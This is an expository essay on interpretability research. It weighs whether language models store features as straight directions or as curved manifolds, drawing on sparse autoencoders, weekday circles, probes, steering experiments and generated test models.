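# Testing the linear representation hypothesis against the manifold hypothesis with generated models

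## What do the linear representation and manifold hypotheses claim?

The linear representation hypothesis and the manifold hypothesis are two accounts, from interpretability research, of how a neural network stores information about its input. According to the linear representation hypothesis, each property that a network stores has its own direction in the space of the network's internal numbers. According to the manifold hypothesis, as researchers use the term in this debate, some properties instead have a curved shape, such as an arc or circle, and the position on the shape gives the property's value.

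Many tools for reading and steering language models assume that the models represent properties as directions, so it matters whether they do. Nobody can look up the true list of properties inside a language model, so researchers also study generated models. These are data generators or small networks that researchers build themselves, so they know which features the models contain or which process produced the data. The ground truth is the features they put in and the values of those features on each input. Researchers can then test whether generated models with straight features or with curved features behave more like a real language model.

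### Activations, features and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. The activation is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. This space has 768 dimensions in the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and 4,096 in Mistral 7B, a later open model.

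A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "is in French" or "day of the week". The term is hard to define more precisely. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the paper that popularized the linear hypothesis. Counting any function of the input as a feature would include mixtures such as "cat plus car", which do not seem to be features in the way that "cat" and "car" do. Counting only properties that people understand would exclude, say, a chemical structure that a protein-folding network discovered before any chemist did. The researchers settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular.

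The best-known example of a direction comes from word embeddings, which are vectors that represent single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". The difference between the vectors for a male word and its female counterpart is roughly the same for each pair, so it can be called a gender direction. This regularity has limits. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, scored 75% on one set of analogies and under 30% on a larger one.

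Written as a formula, the linear representation hypothesis is a claim about how an activation x breaks up:

x = b + z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + zₘwₘ

The network has m features. Feature i has a direction wᵢ, which is the same for every input, and a coefficient zᵢ, which measures how strongly the feature is present in a given input. The vector b is a constant offset. Nearly all the coefficients are zero on any one input, and the average number of non-zero coefficients per input is called L0. A sentence about a French lawyer might have non-zero coefficients for "French", "law", "person" and dozens of other features, out of perhaps millions.

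"Linear" describes only how feature values map to the activation. A feature such as whether a text is about law is still a complicated, nonlinear function of the text's words, as Elhage and colleagues note. They expect features to be stored as directions because a network consists mostly of matrix multiplications, with simple nonlinear steps in between. A neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in one step, but a network would need more layers to extract a feature stored in some other way.

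### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

At most d directions can be mutually perpendicular in a space of d dimensions, and a language model presumably needs far more features than it has dimensions. It can represent them with directions that are only nearly perpendicular, because the number of such directions that fit grows exponentially with d. Storing more features than dimensions this way is called superposition, and it causes interference between features. Suppose the directions for "French" and "law" have length one and a dot product of 0.1, and the "French" feature has strength 1 in a text that has nothing to do with law. Projecting onto the "law" direction then gives 0.1 instead of 0. If features are rarely active together, such errors seldom add up, and the network can filter out the small ones.

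*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) displays the arrangement as a matrix of dot products between all pairs of feature directions. The diagonal entries are strong, and the off-diagonal entries show the leakage from one feature into another. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, features that are important or often active tend to get cleaner directions, while rare ones share.

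Superposition leaves the researcher with an inverse problem, since only x is visible and both the directions and the coefficients are unknown. The usual tool for it is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train on a large collection of activations. In the notation of Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, it has two parts:

- The encoder computes z = ReLU(xW). It multiplies the activation by a matrix W and replaces every negative result with zero, which is what ReLU means. The outcome is a long list of c numbers, and c is usually much larger than d.
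- The decoder computes the reconstruction x̂ = zD. Each row of the matrix D is a direction of length one, and the decoder adds up these rows, weighted by the entries of z.

Training adjusts W and D to minimize the loss ‖x − zD‖² + λR(z). The first term is the squared reconstruction error. R(z) is a penalty that grows with the activity in z, and λ sets the weight given to sparsity relative to accuracy. Some designs instead impose a hard limit on the number of non-zero entries in z. Each of the c units is called a latent, and the rows of D together are called the dictionary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to earlier work on sparse coding and dictionary learning, and reports that by mid-2024 researchers could apply it to models with billions of parameters.

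The decoder reconstructs activations as a sparse sum of fixed directions, the same form that the linear hypothesis proposes. This form is built into the method, so it returns a list of directions for any activations. A small reconstruction error therefore does not confirm that the network's own features are directions.

### Versions of the linear hypothesis

The formula doesn't specify how many of a network's features it covers. Lee and colleagues use Smith's 2024 distinction between a strong version, in which all features that a network uses are linear directions, and a weak version, in which some are. One curved feature would refute the strong version, and researchers have proposed several candidates, including the days of the week. The weak version is almost impossible to refute, so Lee and colleagues doubt that it should be called a hypothesis. The manifold hypothesis contradicts only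 the strong version, since a network could well store "is in French" as a direction and the day of the week as a circle.

A separate ambiguity concerns what it means for a feature to "be" a direction. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish a subspace version (pairs of words that differ only in the feature all differ along one common direction), a measurement version (a linear probe, meaning a weighted sum of the activation's entries, can read the feature off) and an intervention version (adding a fixed vector to the activation changes this feature and no other). They then prove that the versions are connected, and for measurement the argument is short. At its last layer, a language model has a vector λ for the text so far and a vector γ(y) for every possible next word y, and it gives y a probability proportional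 to exp(λ·γ(y)). For two candidate words, this implies

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)).

If all male–female pairs differ along one direction g, the bracket on the right is a positive multiple of g. The log-odds are then a linear function of λ, and g is the probe.

Intervention requires another vector, h, whose dot product with g is positive and whose dot product with the corresponding direction of every independently variable concept is zero. Adding more of h to λ raises the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "roi" over "king".

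The vectors for reading and steering a concept are in general different. Angles between directions are also less meaningful than they look, because one can transform all the word vectors by an invertible matrix and compensate in λ, which changes the angles but leaves the model's predictions exactly the same. Park and colleagues therefore choose a measure of angle under which concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. Under that measure, the reading and steering vectors coincide. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make a more general point in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. A steering vector and a probe are both lists of d numbers, but they change in different ways when one changes the coordinates of the activation space, so a result about one does not automatically support a claim about the other. They regard the linear hypothesis as a family of claims and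 note that none of these claims needs a notion of angle, although much of the evidence for them consists of cosines.

In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, Park and colleagues found common directions for gender, for translation and for the relation of country to capital, but not for the relation of part to whole. Lee and colleagues stress that the proofs hold only for the last layer, while much interpretability work concerns the intermediate layers. The set-up also depends on two-valued concepts with matching word pairs, and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) objects that truthfulness has no such pairs. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* later extended Park and colleagues' formalism to features without a natural opposite, such as "is an animal".

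### Stored linearly, readable linearly

Elhage and colleagues treated linear storage and easy reading as two aspects of the same property. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate them in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. They use "linear representation" to mean that the activation is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a feature's value, x = z₁a₁ + … + zₘaₘ. "Linear accessibility" means that each feature has a probe vector bᵢ such that bᵢ·x is within a small error ε of zᵢ. They ask how many dimensions d a layer needs to hold m features when at most k are active at once.

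If any method of reading is allowed, a classical result from compressed sensing gives the answer: a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. With linear probes the cost is higher. Garg and colleagues prove that on the order of k² log m dimensions suffice and that at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary. Take a million features. Going from 10 active features to 20 raises k log(m/k) from about 115 to about 216, and k² log m from about 1,380 to about 5,530. (The theorems leave the constants open, so only the growth means anything here.)

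The square comes from interference. Probe i returns the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) over all active features j. With k features active, each overlap must stay below about ε/k to keep the total error below ε. The number of dimensions needed for nearly perpendicular vectors grows with the inverse square of the largest overlap allowed.

This still leaves room for exponentially many features, so superposition remains possible under the stricter requirement. The bounds cover the worst case, in which every combination of k features must be readable, and real text may not contain every combination. They are still relevant to sparse autoencoders because each latent applies a linear map and then a ReLU to the activation, and Garg and colleagues show that adding a bias and this kind of nonlinear function to a probe does not make room for many more features.

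Their analysis also shows that the features "cat" and "happy" can both be perfectly readable even if their vectors are at a narrow angle to each other, as long as the "cat" probe is perpendicular to the "happy" vector and the "happy" probe is perpendicular to the "cat" vector.

### The manifold version

A manifold is a curve, a surface or a higher-dimensional counterpart that looks flat when one zooms in far enough. For a feature such as the day of the week, a coefficient that only says "more" or "less" is an awkward fit, since Sunday is next to Monday and not at the far end of a scale. A circle suits it better. Let u and v be two perpendicular directions and give each day an angle θ, in steps of one seventh of a full turn. The feature then adds the vector

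r (cos θ · u + sin θ · v)

to the activation, where r is the radius. As the day changes, this vector runs round a circle. The curve or surface that a feature traces in activation space in this way is its feature manifold.

Bhalla and colleagues build the general case from such pieces and call it an additive mixture of manifolds. Each feature i has its own low-dimensional shape Mᵢ. An activation is the sum

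x = p₁ + p₂ + … , with one point pᵢ on the shape Mᵢ for each active feature i,

and, as before, only a few of the features are active on any one input. Each shape fits inside a flat subspace of kᵢ dimensions, which can be more than the shape itself has: a circle is one-dimensional, but it needs a plane. Superposition carries over too, and sets in when the kᵢ add up to more than d. Bhalla and colleagues present the formula as an idealisation that permits proofs, without claiming that networks obey it. They describe the word "manifold" as partly convention and partly hope, because nobody has established that the curved structures in real networks meet the strict mathematical definition.

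Suppose every shape is a ray, a half-line that starts at the origin and runs along wᵢ. Each point on it is zᵢwᵢ for some zᵢ ≥ 0, and the sum of such points is the linear hypothesis with the offset set to zero. Strictly, the definition covers only bounded shapes, so each ray has to stop at some largest value. The linear model is thus a special case of the manifold model, and finding any number of straight features does not refute the manifold model. The dispute is over whether some of the shapes in real networks are curved, how many are, and whether allowing for curves explains enough to justify a looser model.

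### Why "linear" can include curves

An intermediate formulation keeps the word "linear" and drops the single direction. It has a forerunner in what *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) calls the linear subspace hypothesis, an idea from 2016: all information about a concept, such as whether a verb is singular or plural, sits in one linear subspace. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, state a multidimensional linear representation hypothesis, adapted from earlier work by Engels and co-authors:

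x = ρ₁v₁ + ρ₂v₂ + … , summed over the features present in the input.

Here ρᵢ is a positive number that measures how strongly feature i is present, and vᵢ is a unit vector that can vary between inputs within a fixed subspace Vᵢ. For example, if feature i is the day of the week, ρᵢ indicates whether a day is being discussed, and the position of vᵢ in the plane Vᵢ indicates which one. If vᵢ is the same for every input, this reduces to the ordinary linear hypothesis.

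| Formulation | What one active feature adds | What changes with the input |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | zᵢwᵢ, along a fixed direction | the size |
| Multidimensional linear | ρᵢvᵢ, inside a fixed subspace | the size, and the direction within the subspace |
| Additive mixture of manifolds | a point on a fixed shape | the position on the shape |

The formula is linear in that it adds vectors from flat subspaces. It does not restrict the pattern inside a subspace, which could be a circle, a filled disc or a few separate clusters. It is therefore compatible with the curved features of the manifold hypothesis. Yao and colleagues also observe that circles of days and months are compatible with linearity if features need not be one-dimensional. To get from a subspace to a manifold, Modell and colleagues add an assumption they call continuous correspondence, which requires the values of a feature and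 the vectors vᵢ to match one to one, without jumps. A feature whose values form a cycle must then appear as a closed loop, and one whose values form an interval must appear as a curve with two ends.

The same authors offer a reason why a network might bend a feature. They start from the premise that the next layer reads linearly, which Elhage and colleagues used to argue for directions. If the years 1900 to 1999 lie on a straight line, a linear read-out can rise or fall with the year, but it cannot peak at 1950 and fall off on both sides. It can do so if the representation also bends into another dimension in proportion to the square of the year. Each further power of the year makes more functions readable in one step but needs another dimension. Whether linear reading favours straight features therefore depends on what the later layers need to compute.

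A defender of the linear representation hypothesis can reply that the circle of days is two features, the cosine and the sine, each with its own direction. The algebra allows this, and Elhage and colleagues concede that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. But on a circle of fixed radius, the squares of these two features always add up to the same number, so the features cannot vary independently, and neither means much without the other. This fits poorly with the property Elhage and colleagues rank above linearity, that one can understand each feature without knowing the values of the rest.

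### The older manifold hypothesis

An older "manifold hypothesis" in machine learning is about whole datasets. It claims that real-world data in general lie close to one low-dimensional surface. For example, photographs of one face turning from left to right may have a million pixels each, but a single number, the angle of the head, accounts for most of the difference between them. The manifold hypothesis about features is instead about what one feature contributes to an activation, after separating that contribution from everything else in it.

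*Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) is easy to misread because two claims share that name. It tests the older one on the input embeddings of four language models. These are the vectors a model starts from, one for each token in its vocabulary, before any layer has taken context into account. The test uses the fact that, on a smooth surface of dimension n, the number of points within a distance r of a given point grows like rⁿ. A plot of the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r therefore has slope n, which should stay constant near any one token. A statistically significant change of slope, at a threshold of one in a thousand, counts against the manifold hypothesis at that token.

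The test rejected the hypothesis at 68 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, 33 of 32,016 in Llemma 7B, 40 of 32,016 in Mistral 7B and 54 of 50,254 in Pythia 6.9B. That is about one token in a thousand, roughly the rate such a threshold would produce by chance if applied to each token without correction. The smallest p-values and the estimated dimensions are stronger evidence. Those p-values are between about 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, and according to Robinson and colleagues they allow for the number of tests. A single smooth surface would have the same dimension everywhere, but in GPT-2 the estimated dimension of a token's neighbourhood is 20 or less for a quarter of the tokens and 531 or more for another quarter.

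The authors note that the test holds only for distances below the surface's reach, a measure of how tightly it curves. They had to estimate the reach by inspecting plots. A rejection can therefore reflect strong curvature rather than a true break. They also note that the test does not show what structure the embeddings have instead.

The result barely favors either straight or curved features, because neither model predicts a single smooth surface. With four straight features, at most two of them active at once, each pair fills a flat wedge. Three wedges then meet along each feature's ray, like pages at the spine of a book, which is impossible in a manifold. If some of the rays are replaced by circles, the wedges become curved sheets or tubes, but the local dimension still depends on which features are active.

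## What would each hypothesis lead us to observe?

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a curve very well, so a small reconstruction error is consistent with both hypotheses. Other observations are more informative, but nearly every pattern that a manifold would produce can also be produced by some arrangement of linear features.

### A circle built from directions

Suppose the values of a feature lie evenly around a circle of radius one, and a dictionary has n evenly spaced directions in the plane of the circle. The autoencoder rebuilds each point from the nearest direction alone. For a point at an angle φ to that direction, the best coefficient is cos φ, which leaves a squared error of sin²φ. All angles between −π/n and π/n are equally likely, so the mean error is

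1/2 − (n/4π) · sin(2π/n).

Each point has a squared length of one, so this is also the mean share of squared length lost. It is about 6.45% for n = 7 and 0.3% for n = 32. For large n it is close to π²/(3n²), so doubling the number of directions cuts the loss to about a quarter. A larger dictionary can always reduce the loss further by using more latents for the circle.

The loss disappears with two active latents. If u and v are the axes of the plane, every point is a combination of at most two of the four directions u, −u, v and −v, with no negative coefficients. For example, the point at 30° is 0.87u + 0.5v, and the point at 150° is 0.87(−u) + 0.5v. A ReLU encoder with these four directions computes the coefficients exactly.

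The researcher's settings determine which solution has the lower loss. If the loss includes a penalty of λ for each active latent, the total is 0.003 + λ for the 32 directions used one at a time and 2λ for the four axes used in pairs, so the 32 directions have the lower loss once λ exceeds about 0.003. If the dictionary has room for only seven directions, λ has to exceed about 0.064. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that a sparsity penalty discourages solutions in which two latents are always active, so a dictionary will probably contain many directions for one circle.

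Bhalla and colleagues point out that an accurate autoencoder must preserve the geometry of the activations, whatever that geometry is. How its latents divide up that geometry remains open.

### The days of the week

In the circle of weekdays, which has radius r, day k lies at angle θₖ. We can describe these seven points as values of one circular feature, or as seven ordinary features that each have their own direction in the plane and a strength of either r or zero, with only one active at a time. Both descriptions give the same vectors and the same number of active features, so no measurement on these seven points can distinguish them.

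The reading with seven features is plausible. Neighbouring days have directions with a dot product of 0.62. With r = 1, a "Monday" detector that subtracts slightly more than this and then applies a ReLU gives zero on every other day, so a plane can hold seven features that are never active together. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, features that tended to exclude each other shared a subspace when dimensions were scarce.

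Engels and colleagues tried to make this distinction with statistics. They call a multi-dimensional feature reducible if it splits into independent parts or into parts that are never active together. Their example of the second kind is a code for dog breeds in which each breed has its own axis. To detect such cases, they look for the thin straight band that contains the most points. At the width they use, a band through two corners of a heptagon contains 29% of the points, while the best band on an unbroken circle contains about 22%. Because real activations scatter, such a small difference is hard to rely on.

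The order of the points is more informative. Seven items can be arranged around a circle in 360 different orders, ignoring rotation and reflection, so exclusive features placed at random would rarely be in calendar order. A simple check is to find the shortest closed tour through the seven average activations and see whether it visits the days in order, as Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) did in *Spokes, not a Ring* for every curve they fitted. Finding the days in order would make a random arrangement of exclusive features unlikely, but correlated features could also produce that order.

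Intermediate values are a more direct test. In a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah suggests that if "midnight on Tuesday" has a position between Tuesday and Wednesday, this would be some evidence of a continuous feature. The linear hypothesis could also explain such a position. "Late" may be a separate feature whose direction overlaps slightly with the plane of the days. Adding it would push Monday towards Tuesday even if no position on the circle meant "late on Monday".

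The two explanations predict different shifts for the other days. A fixed vector moves all seven points in the same direction, so if it pushes Monday forward to Tuesday, it pushes Thursday, on the far side of the circle, back to Wednesday. If the days lie on a continuous circle of time, "late" would move every day forward. Engels and colleagues found this forward pattern in Mistral 7B, though Gupta and colleagues report that in Llama 3.1 8B an irrelevant phrase such as "notably dusty" moves the days about as far. To separate the two effects in ordinary text, Gupta and colleagues put each of the seven days into the same passage and subtract the average of the seven resulting points. This removes any shift the days share, so only the remainder can be movement around the circle.

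Averages can also create intermediate points that no single activation occupies. If half the texts that are unsure between Monday and Tuesday have activations at Monday and half at Tuesday, the mean lies between the two. Even true in-between activations could come from two exclusive-looking features that are both active at half strength. That puts the activation on the straight chord between the days, at 0.90 of the radius, where a circular feature would keep it on the arc. (The linear model can escape this too, by raising both strengths to 0.55.)

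Finally, we can test whether later layers use the positions between the days by moving an activation around the circle in equal steps and recording the output. If these layers use a continuous angle, the output should change at an even pace. If they use seven states, the output should stay almost constant near each day and change quickly in between. But close to the output, the log-odds of Tuesday over Monday are a linear function of the activation, so the probabilities shift smoothly along any path, even in a network that represents the days only as seven directions. Gupta and colleagues therefore intervened in an early layer. They found steps there and a smoother change near the output, and concluded that seven separate states describe the days better than a continuous ring.

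An experiment by Engels and colleagues gave a result that fits both hypotheses. They set the activation to a grid of positions in the weekday plane, at many angles and distances from the centre, and found that the predicted day depended mainly on the angle. They took this as a sign that the network treats the circle as one two-dimensional representation, but seven separate directions, each with its own detector, would give the same result. The detector for direction θₖ responds to a point at radius r and angle θ in proportion to r·cos(θ − θₖ), so r does not affect which detector responds most.

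Gupta and colleagues concede that weekdays may be unusually likely to look discrete because there are only seven of them. Colour or temperature would be a fairer test, since both certainly have values in between.

### Which latents fire together

If features are independent directions and the dictionary has found them, each latent fires independently of the others. A manifold needs several latents, and these do not fire independently. In subspace capture, a small fixed group fires whenever the feature is present. In tiling, a latent for one stretch of the curve does not fire on distant stretches. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, uses "shattering" for the extreme case in which every point has its own latent, and "dilution" for the intermediate case in which neighbouring points share some of their latents.

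Bhalla and colleagues measure these links with the Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets. Let sᵢ be +1 if latent i fires on an input and −1 if it does not. The model gives each pattern of firing a probability proportional to

exp( Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ ),

where the first sum runs over pairs of latents and the second over single ones. The number hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires, and the coupling Jᵢⱼ for the direct link between i and j, given all the others. Capture should give positive couplings within the group and shattering should give negative ones. Dilution gives a mixture.

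The four-latent circle already produces a mixed pattern of co-firing. Suppose the feature is present in one text out of a hundred and all its values are equally common. The latents for u and v each fire on 0.5% of texts and fire together on 0.25%, a hundred times as often as they would if they were independent. The latents for u and −u never fire together.

Straight features can produce both positive and negative couplings. The features for "contract" and "court" have a positive coupling because the words appear in the same texts. A hierarchy produces both signs. If the network has one direction for "names a day" and seven more for the individual days, the general feature has a positive coupling with each of the seven because it fires with them, and the seven have negative couplings with each other because they exclude each other. The Ising model removes indirect links, such as the one between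 two latents that fire together only because both fire with a third, but it cannot show whether a direct link comes from a shared curve or from a regularity in the texts.

Two differences remain. Tiles exclude one another to varying degrees, since neighbours overlap and distant tiles do not, while dog breeds exclude one another however similar they are. The strengths of the latents on a manifold also constrain one another, as the cosine and sine do on a circle, whereas "contract" can be strong or weak whatever the strength of "court".

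A defender of straight features could add a feature for "around 1950", another for "around 1955" and so on, with overlaps and coordinated strengths. Olah similarly describes a multi-dimensional feature in the Anthropic note as something like an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features. The two models would then describe the same activations, and the choice between them would depend on whether one curve with a few parameters is a simpler description than a long list of directions plus rules for how they combine.

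### Probes at distant values

A straight feature changes along the same direction everywhere. A linear probe that learns to tell 10 degrees from 15 should therefore also rank 35 above 30. This holds even if the values are unevenly spaced along the line, as long as they stay in order.

On a curve, the direction of change varies from point to point. Suppose the months lie on a circle, 30° apart, and we fit a probe to the step from January to February. On a step that starts k months later, the probe's score changes by cos(30°·k) times its rise on the original step. The score therefore stays the same from April to May, and from July to August it falls by as much as it rose from January to February. On an open curve that turns through less than 90°, the score rises less on other steps but never falls.

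This test works only if the probe learns a change in value. A probe that detects a single value, such as "is Tuesday", works on either model, because a single point on a manifold has a direction like any other feature. Olah makes this point about much of the older evidence for linear representations, which consists of probes and added vectors. The researcher also has to hold back a whole range of values for the test, because if the held-back values are scattered at random, the probe will have learned from close neighbours of each.

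Linear features that each cover a range can produce the same failure. Suppose a network gives each decade its own direction, with a strength that grows from the first year of the decade to the last. A probe fitted to the 1910s works throughout that decade and fails in the 1980s, even though every feature is linear. But this probe works fully up to the decade boundary and then stops working, whereas on a smooth curve its signal would decline gradually, at a rate determined by the curvature.

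### Straight-line interventions

The usual way to steer a model from one value to another is to move the activation along the straight line between them. If the value is a coefficient on one direction, every point on that line is a normal activation for some intermediate value. If the values lie on a circle, as the days of the week might, the line cuts through the interior. Halfway between neighbouring days, the activation's distance from the centre is still 0.90 of the radius, but halfway from Tuesday to Friday it is only 0.22, a region that activations rarely or never reach in normal use.

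Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compare this straight path with a curve fitted to the activations. Along the straight path, the model's answer tended to jump between non-adjacent days, which they call teleportation, whereas along the curve it went through the days in order.

Leaving the normal region is weak evidence for a curve, because it can also happen without one. Suppose the seven days exclude each other and have seven perpendicular directions, with no circle. The midpoint between Tuesday and Friday is still outside the normal region, since it has both features active at half strength and that combination never occurs. Pushing far enough along any direction also leaves the normal region. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models the loss of capability under steering as a function of distance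 from the normal region, without assuming any specific geometry.

The orderly path is also weaker evidence than it seems. A curve through the average activations for each day passes through the averages for Wednesday and Thursday on its way from Tuesday to Friday. Any network would answer "Wednesday" and "Thursday" at those points, whatever the shape of its features, so only the stretches between neighbouring days can distinguish the hypotheses.

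The linear hypothesis has fewer ways to explain results for a continuous quantity. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Straight paths between the activations for two car positions passed through regions where the picture became garbled, and some hit the activation for a third position, making the car jump there. This rules out a single linear feature for position, since activations along the path would then represent the places in between, but the network could still have a set of linear features for overlapping ranges of positions. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steers a language model between predicted distributions with different means. Steering in a straight line pushed the predictions away from the target distributions, while steering along a fitted curve kept them much closer. This result also leaves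 open a set of linear features, each covering a range of means.

### Distance between activations

Nearby points on a feature manifold have similar values. Bhalla and colleagues argue that meaningful distance conflicts directly with the linear hypothesis, which is about directions. If the seven days of the week were perpendicular directions of length one, every pair would be 1.41 apart. If they were evenly spaced around a circle of radius one, days that are one, two and three steps apart would be separated by 0.87, 1.56 and 1.95 in a straight line, and by 0.90, 1.80 and 2.69 along the arc.

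Wurgaft and colleagues compared distances between activations with distances between the model's output probabilities, which they measured along a second curve, fitted to the outputs. For weekdays, the correlation was 0.99 when they measured activation distances along the curve fitted to the activations and 0.89 when they measured them in a straight line. The higher correlation depends on how they build the curves. Gupta and colleagues, who follow the same construction, draw theirs through the seven averages in calendar order. A curve drawn in that order through seven perpendicular points would also have lengths in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3, so it would correlate almost perfectly with any other evenly spaced curve in calendar order. The straight-line correlation is better evidence because it does not require an order in advance and perpendicular points would show no correlation.

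Straight features can still have meaningful distances. In a hierarchy, a Labrador's activation might be "dog" plus "Labrador", a poodle's "dog" plus "poodle", and a Siamese cat's "cat" plus "Siamese". If all these directions are perpendicular and have length one, the Labrador's activation is 1.41 from the poodle's and 2 from the cat's, because the two dogs share the "dog" component.

Correlated features can also produce a circle. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a small autoencoder to compress records of which words appear in a passage of text. Each word is either present or absent, so the data contain twelve separate features for the months and no circular one. The network still arranged the months in order around a circle because of how they are correlated. January, for example, appears with February and December more often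 than with August. If the correlation between two months depends only on how many steps apart they are, and falls off smoothly, then the strongest patterns of variation, apart from a component that all the months share, are a cosine and a sine of the position in the year. A network with too few dimensions to represent every word separately keeps the strongest patterns, and these two place the months on a circle.

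Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding features, which detect whether something is there, from value-coding features, which encode a number such as a coordinate or the sine of an angle. To tell them apart, they ask whether the shape the features form follows the correlations in the data. The circle of months does, but the circle formed by a network that learns addition on a clock face does not, because its training data contain every pair of numbers only once and so give no reason to place one number near another.

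This criterion works well on generated data, where the researcher can choose which values appear together. In ordinary text, neighbouring months appear together and also have similar values, so both explanations predict a circle. Their predictions still differ for texts that mention several months. Presence-coding features add up, so January and February together give the sum of two vectors, nearly twice as long as either, whereas a single circular feature has only one value at a time.

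### Separately trained dictionaries

If a network's features are a fixed set of directions, two well-trained dictionaries should learn the same ones. But a circle has no preferred axes, so one can rotate the four directions u, −u, v and −v by any angle and still reconstruct every point exactly. Rotating the 32 evenly spaced directions also leaves their reconstruction error unchanged. Bhalla and colleagues use this rotational freedom to explain why separately trained autoencoders often learn different individual latents. The autoencoders should still recover the same plane containing the circle, and the same shape within it.

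Bhalla and colleagues compared autoencoders of several designs in this way. The latents' directions and their activity on random text matched poorly. The match was strong on activations from one known manifold, such as colours or days. Some of this agreement was expected, because accurate autoencoders all have to preserve the geometry of the same points.

Dictionaries can also disagree because they are too small. Olah notes in the Anthropic updates that an autoencoder with 13 million features included features for neighbourhoods of San Francisco, while the model also had information about individual coffee shops there. He guesses that at least a hundred times as many features remain to be found. Two dictionaries that each cover a small part of these features will differ even if every feature is straight. When features form a hierarchy, one dictionary may have a latent for "dog" where the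 other has latents for the breeds.

The disagreements between runs should differ depending on their cause. A dictionary that is too small lacks some directions or merges them, but the ones it does find should reappear in the next run. On a continuous manifold, latents from different runs should lie in the same subspace but be rotated relative to each other. Weekdays are again a poor test case because there are only seven points to reconstruct, so a dictionary with seven latents to spare will have one for each day in every run under either hypothesis.

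### Predictions and their linear imitations

| Prediction if the feature is a manifold | Linear model that imitates it | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate values have positions between the known ones | A separate feature, such as "late", overlaps with the plane; or two neighbouring features are active at part strength | A separate feature shifts all values the same way, while a circular feature moves each one forward along the curve |
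| Equal steps along the curve change the output evenly | Near the output, any set of directions gives a smooth change | Whether the change is still even after an intervention in an early layer |
| Latents fire as a fixed group, or exclude each other | Correlated features, exclusive features, or a hierarchy with both | On a manifold, exclusion grows with distance and the strengths obey a fixed relation |
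| A probe for a change in value fails at distant values | Separate features for separate ranges | Gradual decline on a curve, sudden failure at the edge of a range |
| A straight-line intervention leaves the normal region | Exclusive features at half strength, or any push that is too strong | Whether positions between neighbouring values give intermediate outputs |
| Distance reflects difference in value | Correlated features side by side, or features with a common parent | Whether the shape persists when similar values do not appear together in the data |
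| Separate dictionaries disagree on latents but agree on the subspace | Dictionaries too small for all the features, or split at different levels of a hierarchy | Latents turned within one subspace, as opposed to missing or merged latents |

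## How are models with known features generated?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a generator of artificial activations in which every feature is a direction. They use it mainly to compare sparse autoencoder designs, but they also propose that researchers could build synthetic models under different representation hypotheses, train sparse autoencoders on each, and compare the course of training with that on a language model. If training on the language model resembles training on one of the synthetic models, that is some evidence for the hypothesis used to build that synthetic model.

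Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose this test in one sentence but don't carry it out. Their generator covers only the linear hypothesis. They list feature manifolds as a future extension, along with the Minkowski representation hypothesis, in which the softmax step inside a transformer produces polytopes (solids with flat faces) in activation space.

The proposed comparison does not require knowing the language model's true features. It uses only quantities that researchers can measure for both the generated model and the language model, such as the reconstruction error at a given L0 or the number of latents that never fire. But a generator needs many settings besides the shape of the features, including how many there are, how often each is active and which ones occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they do not know the right values for a language model, and that real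 networks may have properties nobody has thought to model. A poor match could therefore come from a wrong setting rather than a wrong hypothesis, and a good match is weak evidence if the rival hypothesis would match equally well. Their linear generator already reproduces several known behaviours of autoencoders trained on language models, so those behaviours do not require curved features, although curved features might produce them too.

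### Three kinds of generated model

The simplest kind of generated model contains no network. A program produces activations by drawing random numbers, multiplying vectors by them and adding the results. The researcher knows every feature's direction or shape and its value on every sample. It is uncertain whether any network would store features this way. No later layer reads these activations, so an intervention has no output to measure. Researchers can use such data to study how latents fire together or how probes generalize, but not how a network uses a feature.

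Another approach is to train a small network on data from a known process. The researcher then knows what went into the data but has to find out how the network represents it. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, the input is a list of feature values, which the network multiplies by a matrix to get a shorter list. Each input feature therefore has a direction, given by one column of the matrix, but training determines the columns' lengths and arrangement. In networks with more layers, a feature is not guaranteed to have a direction. If the process behind the data has a hidden angle, the network might store it as a circle, as a set of separate directions, or not at all. The researcher therefore has to discover the shape of the features by experiment, rather than assuming it as when generating activations directly.

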